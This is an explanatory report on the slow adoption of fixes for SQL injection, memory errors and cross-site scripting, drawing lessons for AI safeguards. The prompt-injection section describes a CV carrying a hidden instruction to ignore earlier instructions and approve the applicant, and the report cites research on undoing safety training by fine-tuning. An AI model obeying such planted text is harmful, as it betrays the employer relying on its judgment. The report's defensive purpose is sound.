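# Why known fixes for whole classes of software bugs spread slowly, and what that predicts for AI safeguards

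## What a vulnerability class is, and what counts as an AI safeguard

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. Most of these flaws come from mistakes that programmers repeat from one program to the next, and engineers have long known how to write software that prevents every instance of some of these mistakes. Yet several kinds, including SQL injection (an attack on databases) and memory-handling errors, stayed common for decades after the fix was public. The usual explanations are that software makers had little to gain from the fix, old code was too costly to change, programmers never learned the safe way, or their tools made the dangerous way the easy one.

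Companies are now building AI models into ordinary products. Like a software fix, a safeguard that keeps a model from doing harm has to get from the people who devise it to the systems that others use. People disagree about how long this will take. A handful of companies run the most capable models and can change them centrally, which might shorten the delay. But many AI safeguards only reduce the kind of danger that the classic software fixes eliminated.

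A vulnerability class is a group of security bugs that share one cause and that a single change in how people write software can prevent. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, lists kinds of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). Another public catalogue, CVE, numbers each disclosed vulnerability in a particular product. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI ask software makers to put an accurate CWE label on every CVE record, because nobody can track a class over time without these labels.

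### SQL injection on a login page

Most websites keep their user accounts in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. When someone logs in, the site's program has to find out whether an account exists with that name and password. The simplest way to write the command is to join pieces of text, and Ca' Foscari University of Venice's *Task 1*, an exercise for security students, has them attack a query of this shape:

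```
query = "SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND pass = '" + pass + "'"
```

If the visitor types `anna` and `rosebud`, the database receives a harmless command:

```
SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE name = 'anna' AND pass = 'rosebud'
```

The quotation marks show the database where each value begins and ends. But the visitor can type a quotation mark too. Suppose an attacker enters `' OR 1=1 -- ` as the name and `x` as the password:

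```
SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE name = '' OR 1=1 -- ' AND pass = 'x'
```

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early, so everything after it becomes part of the command. The condition `1=1` is true for every account, and the two hyphens turn the password test into a comment, so the database returns every account. A program that treats any returned row as proof of a valid login then lets the attacker in. This exact string seldom works any more, as the training company PentesterLab explains in *OR 1=1 -- is Dying* (2024), but other strings can use the same flaw to read or alter the rest of the database.

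A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text separately:

```
query = "SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE name = ? AND pass = ?"
run(query, name, pass)
```

The program fixes the structure of the command while the question marks are still empty, then fills in the values, which are treated only as data. The hostile name now produces a search for an account literally called `' OR 1=1 -- `, which does not exist, so the login fails. This works without anyone having to list dangerous characters or guess what an attacker might try.

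In this method, a question mark can stand for a value, but not for a table name, a column name or a sort direction. For those cases, OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a widely used guide from a security non-profit, tells programmers to map the visitor's choice to a fixed list of permitted names or to redesign the query.

### Buffer overflows and cross-site scripting

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, and a buffer overflow happens when the program writes past its end. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, give a four-line example in C. A variable called `target` holds the number 5, and next to it in memory is an array with room for 100 numbers, at positions 0 to 99. The program writes a 7 to position 100. C does not check the position, so the 7 replaces the 5 in `target`. An attacker who controls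 the overflowing data can overwrite values that determine what the program does next, and may be able to run their own code. A memory-safe language such as Rust, Java or Go stores each array's length and checks positions against it before accessing memory. Writing to position 100 then produces an error, and `target` still holds 5. Each check takes a little time, but Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, an account of the methods Google's security engineers use, says the slowdown is often negligible, since compilers can leave out checks they can prove unnecessary. Memory safety also covers other errors, notably the use of memory that the program has already given back.

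Cross-site scripting attacks the people who visit a website. A web page is text in which tags, written in angle brackets, give instructions to the browser, and a `<script>` tag makes the browser run a program. Suppose a site lets visitors leave comments and copies each comment into the page unchanged. An attacker can post a comment that contains a script tag, and the browser of everyone who later opens the page will run the attacker's program, with access to whatever that person can see and do on the site. Automatic output encoding prevents this. Before the site's software inserts a comment, it replaces each character that has a special meaning with a code that the browser displays as ordinary text, so that `<` becomes `&lt;`. Visitors then see the comment as the attacker typed it, but the program doesn't run. CISA and FBI recommend web frameworks that encode output automatically, because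 developers then don't have to remember to do it for every piece of text, but they warn that some edge cases remain.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, traces all of these to one recurring problem, in which a system receives data and executes it as an instruction. (David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and publishes under that name.) This description closely fits SQL injection and cross-site scripting, where a quotation mark or an angle bracket can be enough to make the system treat the attacker's text as instructions. It fits buffer overflows more loosely, because an overflow first damages other data, like the 7 in `target`, and the attacker needs a further step to reach the instructions. That step is possible because, as Williams-King and colleagues point out, modern computers keep code and data in the same memory.

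### Patches, obstacles and complete fixes

If someone reports the faulty login query, a programmer can fix it, but the next query a colleague writes may introduce another vulnerability. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes this kind of patching as the industry's first response to memory errors, and notes that it leaves users exposed to every bug nobody has found yet.

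Programmers can also make attacks harder. Against SQL injection, they can "escape" the visitor's text, which means marking each quotation mark so that the database reads it as an ordinary character. OWASP strongly discourages relying on this, because the rules differ between databases and the method is not guaranteed to stop every attack. Against buffer overflows, compilers can place a known value, called a canary, where an overflow is likely to overwrite it, and the program raises an alarm if the value has changed. Such measures slow programs down, and attackers keep finding ways round them. Programmers can also search for bugs by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large amounts of malformed input. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but Google reports vulnerabilities in code that engineers had fuzzed extensively. Kern explains that a test covers only some runs of a program, whereas a program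 is safe only if no possible run misbehaves, including runs on input that an attacker has chosen.

A complete fix makes a vulnerability class impossible, but only that class, and only in code that uses the fix. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) notes that Rust rules out buffer overflows in its safe code, but a Rust program can still contain SQL injection. In *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), CISA and the FBI caution that programmers can switch off the guarantees of some memory-safe languages, and that a new component in a safe language does nothing for the unsafe libraries around it. A complete fix can also have benefits beyond security. When the developers of Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, had a QR code generator in Rust, they could remove the protective enclosure that an unsafe version needed, and it ran 20 times faster.

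### Four steps from idea to installed base

A fix goes through four steps before it protects most people, and it can stall at any of them. First, someone publishes it and specialists accept that it works. Second, someone packages it in a tool, so that programmers can use it without building it themselves. Parameterised queries reached the second step when database libraries began to accept placeholders.

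The third step is to make the fix a safe default, so that the protection applies unless someone deliberately turns it off. This takes much more than packaging the fix, as Kern shows. The standard database function in the language Go supports placeholders, but it accepts any text as the command, so a programmer can still give it a query with a stranger's input joined on. The function can't detect the mistake, because finished text holds no record of where its parts came from. Google's engineers therefore put a wrapper around functions of this kind that accepts only a special type of text, which programmers can build only from words written in the program's own source code. Code that joins a stranger's input to a query no longer compiles. Anyone who needs an exception must get approval from a team of experts.

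The last step is reaching the installed base, meaning all the copies of a system in use, old and new. A framework that encodes output by default in its latest release does not protect a website still running the previous one. CISA and the FBI acknowledge how much work this step takes when they advise manufacturers to write new code in memory-safe languages first and to move the most exposed old code over time.

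Adoption lag is the time from a fix becoming publicly available to its protecting a stated share of the systems in use. The share must be stated because a fix may reach half of all systems quickly and take many years to reach the last tenth. The steps also help to interpret complaints about slowness. CISA's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* criticizes manufacturers for still shipping the flaw after two decades of available remedies. By that account, the fix was known and packaged all along, but the delay could have come from either the defaults or the old code.

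### Prompt injection

Large language models, the AI models behind chatbots, have a new form of an old software problem, the confusion of data with instructions. David C describes a recruitment system that sends a model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, followed by the CV. One applicant has added a hidden instruction to ignore the earlier ones and approve the candidate for interview. A human recruiter would not notice it, but the model receives it with everything else and may act on it.

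This is prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions in text that it was only meant to work on. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, only a way to get a document into it. The developer has joined a trusted instruction to a stranger's text, much as the careless programmer did with the login query. But a database treats commands and values differently once it can tell them apart, whereas a language model takes in everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Whether a language model can have an equivalent of the question mark in a parameterised query is contested, and David C doubts it.

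### Kinds of AI safeguard and who must act

An AI safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from an AI system. It can be in the model's training, in filters around the model, in the permissions the model gets, or in the files and outputs that people pass on. Some bodies use the word more narrowly. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only misuse safeguards, which developers of the most advanced models put in place to stop users obtaining harmful information or actions. That leaves out the recruiter, who needs protection but is not trying to misuse anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as any protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, which covers both cases.

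How fast a safeguard is adopted depends mostly on who decides to put it in place. In this report, the provider is the company that trains and runs a model, and the deployer is the organisation that builds a product on it.

| Where the safeguard sits | Example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests | The provider |
| Filters around the model | A second program that blocks harmful requests or answers | The provider, for models on its own servers |
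| Permissions and isolation | An assistant that reads strangers' email but cannot send any | Each deployer |
| File format | Model files that hold numbers and no runnable code | Publishers of models, and makers of the software that opens them |
| Output marking | A hidden pattern in a generated image | The provider to add it, and websites or other readers to check for it |

Training and filters are the safeguards a provider can change for all its customers at once. Training can include removing dangerous material from the data a model learns from, or deliberately attacking the model and teaching it to resist. Filters can screen requests, answers and the model's intermediate reasoning. Both make successful attacks rarer but don't rule them out. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that for major models released up to July 2025, prompt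 injection succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. Developers therefore layer several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

A provider gives up central control when it releases an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The provider cannot update downloaded copies, and filters on its servers do not cover them. The model keeps its safety training, but anyone who has the files can train it further. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to make dangerous knowledge hard to restore.

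Each deployer has to set permissions and isolation for its own product, because only the deployer decides which tools and records the model can reach. David C recommends that a model reading a stranger's text have no more privileges than the stranger. Database administrators follow the same reasoning when they give a website's account access only to the tables it needs. A deployer can also run the model in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the internet or from most files, or require a person to confirm each plan before the model carries it out. The hidden line in the CV may still sway the model's score, but no wording can make the system send an invitation if it has no means of sending one.

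File formats are closer to conventional software security. Programmers often save models with pickle, a Python storage format whose files can contain commands that run as soon as someone opens them. *Vulnerability Abundance* lists pickle among the ways Python allows code injection. A format that stores only the model's numbers and their layout cannot hold commands, so it removes this danger completely, but it doesn't affect what the model writes once it is running.

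Output marking takes effect after the model has produced its output. A watermark can be placed in the choice of words or in slight changes to pixels or a sound wave, and a signed record attached to a file can identify its source. Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove or forge such signals with fairly simple processing, and that companies apply them inconsistently. Marking has to spread to the sites that show images as well as the companies that generate them, because even a watermark in every new image would not inform the public until those sites checked for it.

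## How long SQL injection and its relatives have lasted

In 1998 the hackers' magazine *Phrack* published an article on how visitors to a website could insert their own text into its database commands. David C, who places the first descriptions of SQL injection in the 1990s, links to it. On 28 June 2004 a test release of MySQL, a free database that many websites use, introduced prepared statements, another name for parameterised queries. That date, from CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), applies only to MySQL. Users of other databases may have had parameterised queries sooner, so 2004 is a cautious starting point for measuring the adoption lag.

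By 2007 MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CWE and CVE catalogues, was calling a vulnerability "unforgivable" if it came from a well-documented mistake, had an obvious line of attack and took trivial effort to exploit (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). According to CISA, three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met that standard two decades ago. In 2009 a group of researchers agreed on the first list of the 25 most dangerous programming errors. Joe Jarzombek, a CWE board member, compared it with the 2025 list and found five entries on both, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The 2009 list wasn't based on scores, though, so the overlap doesn't show whether these bugs became more or less common in between.

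Nineteen years after the MySQL release, attackers used SQL injection against MOVEit, a program that organisations use to transfer files. Its maker, Progress, issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June 2023, and during those weeks a criminal group called Cl0p claimed responsibility for the attacks. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security firm Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected. Those organisations had bought or relied on a product that contained faulty queries they had not written.

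CISA (2024) announced its joint alert with the FBI on 25 March 2024. The alert mentions only a "managed file transfer application", but Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024) identifies MOVEit as the software that prompted the alert. The agencies asked senior executives at software companies to order a formal review of their code, and asked customers to find out whether their suppliers had done one.

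### Two accounts of the present

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. David C, by contrast, says SQL injection is now rare in websites. By his account, attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few were protected against such attacks. A decade of break-ins and data leaks, he says, then led to better defaults.

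The two accounts imply very different adoption lags. If David C is right, the class went from first description to rarity in a little over twenty years, at least on the web. He gives no figures for the peak or the decline, so his account rests on his and his colleagues' experience. Someone who read MITRE's list as a measure of how common the bug is would conclude that the fix had barely begun to work, but MITRE's figures don't measure that.

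A newer list would help, but MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) had no announcement of a 2026 edition as of late November. The 2025 edition came out on 11 December.

### How MITRE ranks weaknesses

For the 2025 list, MITRE took 39,080 CVE records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) sets out the calculation. Each weakness gets a score for how many records name it as the root cause, and another for how severe those records are on average, using a standard severity scale called CVSS:

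```
frequency = (its records - fewest for any weakness) / (most - fewest)
severity  = (its average - lowest in the data) / (highest - lowest)
score     = frequency x severity x 100
```

Suppose the commonest weakness had 7,001 records and the rarest had one. A weakness with 3,501 records would get a frequency of 0.5. If its average severity were four-fifths of the way up the range, its score would be 40. (These numbers are invented.)

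The formula doesn't account for how much software exists, how many people use it or how many people are looking for bugs. A flaw in a plugin with fifty users adds as much to the frequency as a flaw in MOVEit. To get a rate, MITRE would have to divide by something like the number of programs that use a database, and nobody has that number.

The counts have been growing for reasons that have little to do with how well people program. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), SQL injection gained almost 1,000 records over the previous year's list and cross-site scripting more than 3,000. MITRE expected most weaknesses to rise because the total number of CVE records had risen. The organisations that publish the records also supplied a weakness label for 67% of them, up from 53%. Bugs count as SQL injection only if someone labels them that way, so better labelling alone can raise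 a class's count.

Much of the growth comes from WordPress, a website-building program that people extend with thousands of small plugins. According to a summary on the programmers' news site daily.dev, there were 48,185 CVE records for 2025, 20.6% more than in 2024, and WordPress plugins were the main cause of the rise. Two firms that specialise in WordPress plugin security, Patchstack and Wordfence, accounted for over 10,000 records, more than a fifth of the total. In September 2026 CISA stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability bulletins, and *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) describes a surge in bug reports driven by AI. If AI tools find more of the bugs that already exist, the count will rise without any change in the software.

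Even SQL injection's move from third place to second may mean very little. It moved up because out-of-bounds writes, which include many buffer overflows, dropped from second to fifth. In 2025 MITRE stopped folding narrow labels into a simplified set of 130, and heap-based buffer overflows, one kind of out-of-bounds write, then appeared on the list under their own name. The change in labeling therefore probably explains some of the apparent fall in out-of-bounds writes and some of the apparent rise of SQL injection.

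A longer series gives David C some support. Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations*, report 1,101 SQL injection records in 2008, 741 in 2021 and 1,789 in 2022. No year exceeded the 2008 figure until 2022. A change in who was reporting seems a more likely cause of the jump from 2021 to 2022 than a sudden increase in programmers' carelessness.

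Shares of all records are a little more informative than raw counts. Dennis and colleagues put SQL injection at 5.9% of the records from 1999 to 2023. *Measuring the Absolute and Relative Prevalence of SQL Concatenations and SQL-Identifier Injections*, a follow-up by Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues from the same University of South Florida group, gives 4.5% for 2014 to 2023. The share before 2014 must therefore have been above 5.9%, which fits a peak around 2010. But the share was back up to 7.1% in 2022, and it can also fall because people report more bugs of other kinds.

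### What attackers use

CISA keeps a separate catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have used against real systems. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, the same formula applied to 182 of these records, from June 2024 to June 2025, produces a very different order:

| Weakness | Rank among all records | Rank among exploited records | Exploited records |
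|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1st | 10th | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2nd | Outside the top ten | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5th | 3rd | 12 |
| Use of memory already given back | 7th | 2nd | 14 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9th | 1st | 20 |

In operating-system command injection, a close relative of SQL injection, the computer runs a stranger's text as a system command. This flaw accounted for five times as many exploited records as SQL injection. Memory errors also ranked much higher here than on the main list, taking three of the top ten places, although Google has sharply reduced them in Android.

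Four records out of 182 is few for the second most dangerous weakness in software. MITRE cautions that the ranks below tenth are unstable, because the weakness in eleventh place also had only four records and one more or fewer could change the order. MITRE suggests several reasons why the two lists differ. Scanning tools find some kinds of bug easily, which swells the main list. Attackers prefer flaws that give them something valuable, such as the ability to run their own code. Defenders notice some attacks more readily than others, so the exploited list may miss those that are harder to detect.

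Another weakness of the exploited list as a measure of harm is that it counts flaws, not victims. A flaw gets one record whether attackers use it against ten people or 95 million, so a year with only one exploited SQL injection flaw could look good even if that flaw did as much harm as the one in MOVEit.

CISA's own review of the exploited catalogue, from August 2026, paints a gloomier picture. Zorz reports that 41.5% of the entries belong to "stubborn weaknesses", types that have been on the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. According to Oligo Security, which sells security software, CISA also names SQL injection as one of six main drivers of real break-ins. The 41.5% is good evidence that attackers keep returning to old kinds of mistake, but it combines several classes, including memory errors, and covers more than a thousand entries built up over years. MITRE's four out of 182 is the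 more direct figure for SQL injection in particular and for recent attacks.

### What programmers write

Momeni and colleagues examined source code directly, so their results don't depend on who reports what. Their program searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, for Java, PHP and C# files that call a standard function for running database commands. In three months it collected 4,762,175 files from 944,316 projects. The researchers removed duplicates and files without SQL, which left 2,883,293. They then used text patterns to find files that built at least one command by joining pieces of text, as in the faulty login query.

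They found such joining in 42% of the Java files, 91% of the PHP files and 56% of the C# files. The method was 93.4% accurate in a hand check of 1,155 files.

These percentages are shares of files that already contain SQL, so the 91% figure for PHP does not apply to all PHP code or all PHP websites. The researchers call the files "web-application files", but when they later examined 152 of the applications, only 88 were for the web. Joining text is also dangerous only if a stranger controls one of the pieces. Dennis and colleagues looked by hand at files that joined table or column names into commands, and in about half of them could see that the programmer had used fixed values or cleaned the input first.

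To find out how many applications an attacker could break, the team installed and attacked some of those with files that their program had flagged for joining a table or column name into a command. An attack succeeded if an injected command did something visible, typically making the database pause. The team counted an application as safe if they could not install and exploit it within two hours.

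They broke into 20 of the 88 web applications, or 22.7%. The rate was highest for PHP, at 15 of 40 applications, compared with 4 of 21 for Java and 1 of 27 for C#. Only two of the 20 were student projects, so student work does not explain the result.

The 22.7% figure is not an estimate for web applications in general, because the team started from suspicious files. Only 9.5% of the files with SQL joined a name into a command. For the applications the team examined, the true figure is probably worse than the reported one, because it tested only one file in each and happened to find 25 other applications with ordinary SQL injection.

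The study is strong evidence that the unsafe habit is common in public code. It can't show whether the habit is dying out, because it used one snapshot and did not compare older files with newer ones. GitHub also keeps projects abandoned long ago. Some of those 20 applications may be running in a hospital or a shop, and others may have run only on their author's computer.

### Why placeholders cannot hold names

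All 20 of the broken applications failed at a point that parameterised queries do not cover. Suppose a site lets visitors choose how to sort a list of accounts:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM accounts ORDER BY " + column
```

The programmer expects a column name such as `name`. A visitor who sends `name, SLEEP(3600)` instead can stall the database for an hour, and a more complex addition can extract data.

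A question mark can't solve this, because the database prepares the command before it receives the values. It needs the names of the tables and columns at that stage to check that they exist and to plan how to fetch the rows, so a placeholder can only hold data for the finished command to work on. If the programmer put a question mark after `ORDER BY` anyway, the database would typically treat `name` as the same text for every row and have nothing to sort by.

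Momeni and colleagues checked ten database libraries in four programming languages and found none with a placeholder for names. One had no prepared statements at all. WordPress added a placeholder for names to its own query function in October 2022, but that function works by escaping the text. WordPress also left the placeholder out of the main documentation page for wpdb, the set of database tools that includes the function. In 2019 Cetin and colleagues described a private prototype of prepared statements that accept names, so database makers could perhaps close the gap.

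Until they do, programmers have to check the visitor's choice against a fixed list every time, as OWASP advises. This is easy to forget, as a 2023 CVE record for an inventory program shows. The programmer passed the query through the `prepare` function and used placeholders for the page limits, but inserted the sort column's name directly from the visitor's request. Sorting was also the most common weak point in the GitHub applications, accounting for 12 of the 20.

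This gap explains only a small part of the problem. Momeni and colleagues read all 3,757 SQL injection records published in 2022 and 2023 and found enough detail to classify 2,841 of them. Names caused 300 of these, or 10.6%. The share rose from 8.6% in 2022 to 12.7% in 2023, but the rise may not be real, because a larger fraction of the 2023 records could not be classified.

Prepared statements would have prevented all the other cases that Dennis and colleagues examined from 2022. In many of them the programmer was already using a library that offered prepared statements, and in large programs the cause was often a single query written without one. Roughly nine in ten of these flaws had a complete fix available to the programmer who wrote them.

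### Where SQL injection survives

Many published reports of SQL injection involve small add-ons and free projects. Momeni and colleagues found that most of the reports concerned PHP web applications, commonly built with WordPress. In July 2026 the public vulnerability database GCVE listed 28,869 entries for SQL injection. One is for a plugin that connects a WordPress contact form to HubSpot, a marketing service. The plugin's flaw has no known exploitation. Another entry, from April 2026, is for a free online shopping portal written in PHP, and a working attack on it is public. SQL injection clearly persists in such software, but the number of people it puts at risk is much less clear because the entries don't include user counts.

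For large websites with professional developers, the evidence leans towards David C's account of a decline. His testimony, the higher share of records before 2014 and the low number of exploited flaws all suggest one. Measuring the decline properly would require testing the same sample of live websites every year, and none of this evidence comes from such a test.

Business software that customers install on their own machines has had fewer known cases, but some have been very serious. In August 2026 CISA added an SQL injection flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis tool, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers without an account could make themselves administrators and take sensitive data. Metabase automatically patched the copies in its own cloud, but customers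 who ran their own copies had to install the patch themselves.

New products have SQL injection flaws too. A post collected on home.social's *#cisa* page reports that CISA also listed one in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects other programs to AI models. LiteLLM was built for language models, so its developers wrote the faulty query long after MySQL began supporting prepared statements.

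## The view that nobody was paid to adopt the fix

Most of the programmers who left SQL injection flaws in recent software had a complete fix available. One explanation is that they and their employers gained little from using it. Zabierek and Lord, who both ran the US government's campaign for safer software until 2025, blame an industry whose incentives reward speed to market over customers' safety (*Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as writing in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak.

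This argument dates back to at least 2001, when Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as missing technology does. A research field grew up around the idea, and Anderson and Moore later wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives were becoming as important to dependable systems as technical design.

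### Who pays when a system fails

Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security than the European banks. Anderson argues that they had a reason to spend the money well.

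The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways. But the banks used much the same technology under different rules about who paid, so the comparison is better evidence than most of what people cite on this subject.

Anderson concludes from such cases that, as a general rule, trouble is likely wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. Commercial software fits this rule well. The maker of MOVEit wrote the faulty queries, but much of the harm fell on its customers and the people whose records those customers held.

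Insecure software also harms people who took no part in the sale. Even buyers who care about security will mostly pay to prevent their own losses. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which someone might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals using that computer to attack Amazon. A shop choosing a website system is in a similar position, since its customers bear some of the losses if their data leaks.

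### Why makers ship first

Anderson also explains why a software company might neglect security even if its managers worry about it. A program usually becomes more useful as more people use it, the first copy may cost millions to produce while the next costs almost nothing, and customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company that arrives late with a safer product may find no buyers. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

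A company that sells a platform, such as an operating system, also has to attract developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and why application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. The same reasoning may apply to database libraries. A library that refused any command built by joining text would have stopped most SQL injection, but it would also have rejected a lot of working code, and programmers could have chosen a more permissive library.

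### A market for lemons in software

Even if buyers want security and would pay for it, they have to be able to recognise it, and a customer looking at a login page can't see whether the query behind it uses placeholders. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

In Anderson's simple example, a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will accept that, so only lemons are for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

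Software makers, unlike car owners, choose the quality of what they sell. In an invented example, a customer would pay $300 for a program known to be secure and $200 for one known to be insecure, because the insecure one brings an expected $100 in losses. Producing and supporting the program costs the maker $150 a copy, and making it secure adds $40. Security is worthwhile here, since $40 of work prevents $100 of expected losses. But if buyers can't tell the products apart, every maker gets the same price, and that price depends on how many of the products are secure.

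| Share of products that are secure | Price | Profit on a secure copy | Profit on an insecure copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | $300 | $110 | $150 |
| Half | $250 | $60 | $100 |
| Almost none | $200 | $10 | $50 |

Whatever the others do, a maker earns $40 more a copy by leaving the security out. As more makers do this, the price falls to $200 and each of them earns $50 a copy, instead of the $110 they would have earned if they had all kept it in. A single company that went back to secure products would earn only $10. Akerlof's explanation is that the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers, by raising the average, and hardly at all to the seller who provides it.

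Akerlof also showed that such a market can vanish. In his example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price up to 2, owners offer only the cars whose quality is below the price, so the average quality on offer is half the price. Buyers value that average car at three quarters of the price, so they refuse to buy. No car is sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Software markets have not collapsed like this, presumably because people need the programs and another copy costs almost nothing to make, but the quality of the software suffers.

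The model depends on falling prices, so it fits free WordPress plugins and hobby projects badly. It also assumes that sellers know the quality of their product, but a software company often doesn't know how many bugs its product contains, though it knows or could easily find out whether its programmers have to use parameterised queries. A company should therefore find it easier to advertise a complete fix honestly than to advertise its product as secure in general.

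Akerlof lists several ways markets cope with hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the brand in future. Licences and diplomas certify people's skills, although the certifier has to be credible.

Software buyers have long tried certification, and Anderson describes how it went wrong. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government tested the products it meant to rely on. European governments then let the vendor pay for the test, and the later international scheme, the Common Criteria, kept that arrangement, so vendors could look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls sixty years of security standards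 and testing "at best a partial success".

British officials have since accepted part of this diagnosis. Martin reports that the government's impact assessment for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill lists the "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers" as a reason customers struggle to judge security.

### What breaches cost firms

Security practitioners tend to doubt that breaches ruin the companies that suffer them. If breaches did, those companies would demand safer software, whether or not they could easily recognise it. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, sums up the doubt as "TJX is up". TJX, a retailer, had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. The essayist had worked for a few organisations that treated a breach as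 a threat to their existence, but privately thought share prices showed otherwise.

The TJX story is weak evidence about what breaches cost. Share prices move for many reasons, so an analyst has to use the rest of the market to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the breach. If a retailer's shares fall by 3% on the day it announces a breach, and similar retailers' shares fall by 2%, the breach explains about one percentage point. The comparison gets harder over the following months, as sales, interest rates and many other things change. TJX's shares might have risen further without the breach. TJX is also a single company, and practitioners probably remember it because its recovery was so striking.

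The story is better evidence of what security staff believed when they asked for money. Managers who think shareholders will forget a breach have less reason to pay for a change that shows no benefit in a good year.

A breach can be very expensive without the cost falling on anyone who could have prevented it. Martin cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. That is a loss to the whole economy, and a parliamentary committee looking at such attacks warned of "a huge increase in the private ownership of public risk".

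TJX and Jaguar Land Rover are not software companies, so their losses show how much reason customers have to look for secure products. Such losses reach a software maker only if its customers sue or leave, and Anderson's account of switching costs explains why many stay.

*Security Mindset* reports that the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how much its leaders supported security work, mainly through incentives. One of the essayist's employers paid its leaders bonuses for low defect rates and quick repairs. This agrees with Anderson, but it is one person's experience, without figures, and leaders who reward security may also hire better programmers, which could partly explain the lower defect rates.

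### The American pledge

In 2024 CISA tried to get companies to compete on security. It invited makers of business software to sign a voluntary pledge as part of its Secure by Design campaign, and 68 did so on 8 May. Each promised to show measurable progress within a year towards seven goals. These included reducing whole classes of vulnerability, increasing the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and having fewer products with default passwords.

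Six months later, 248 companies had signed. In The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, the CISA adviser who helped lead the effort, counted "maybe 15 or so" reports of concrete, measurable progress. That was not a bad result at the time, since no company had yet reached its deadline. He mentioned that Microsoft had expanded multi-factor authentication, Google had improved how it develops secure code, and Fortinet, which makes security equipment, had started requiring customers to receive automatic updates.

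CISA did not plan to expel companies that did nothing. Cable wanted them to stay on the list so that customers could see who had failed to report. He also hoped that an independent organisation would judge the results.

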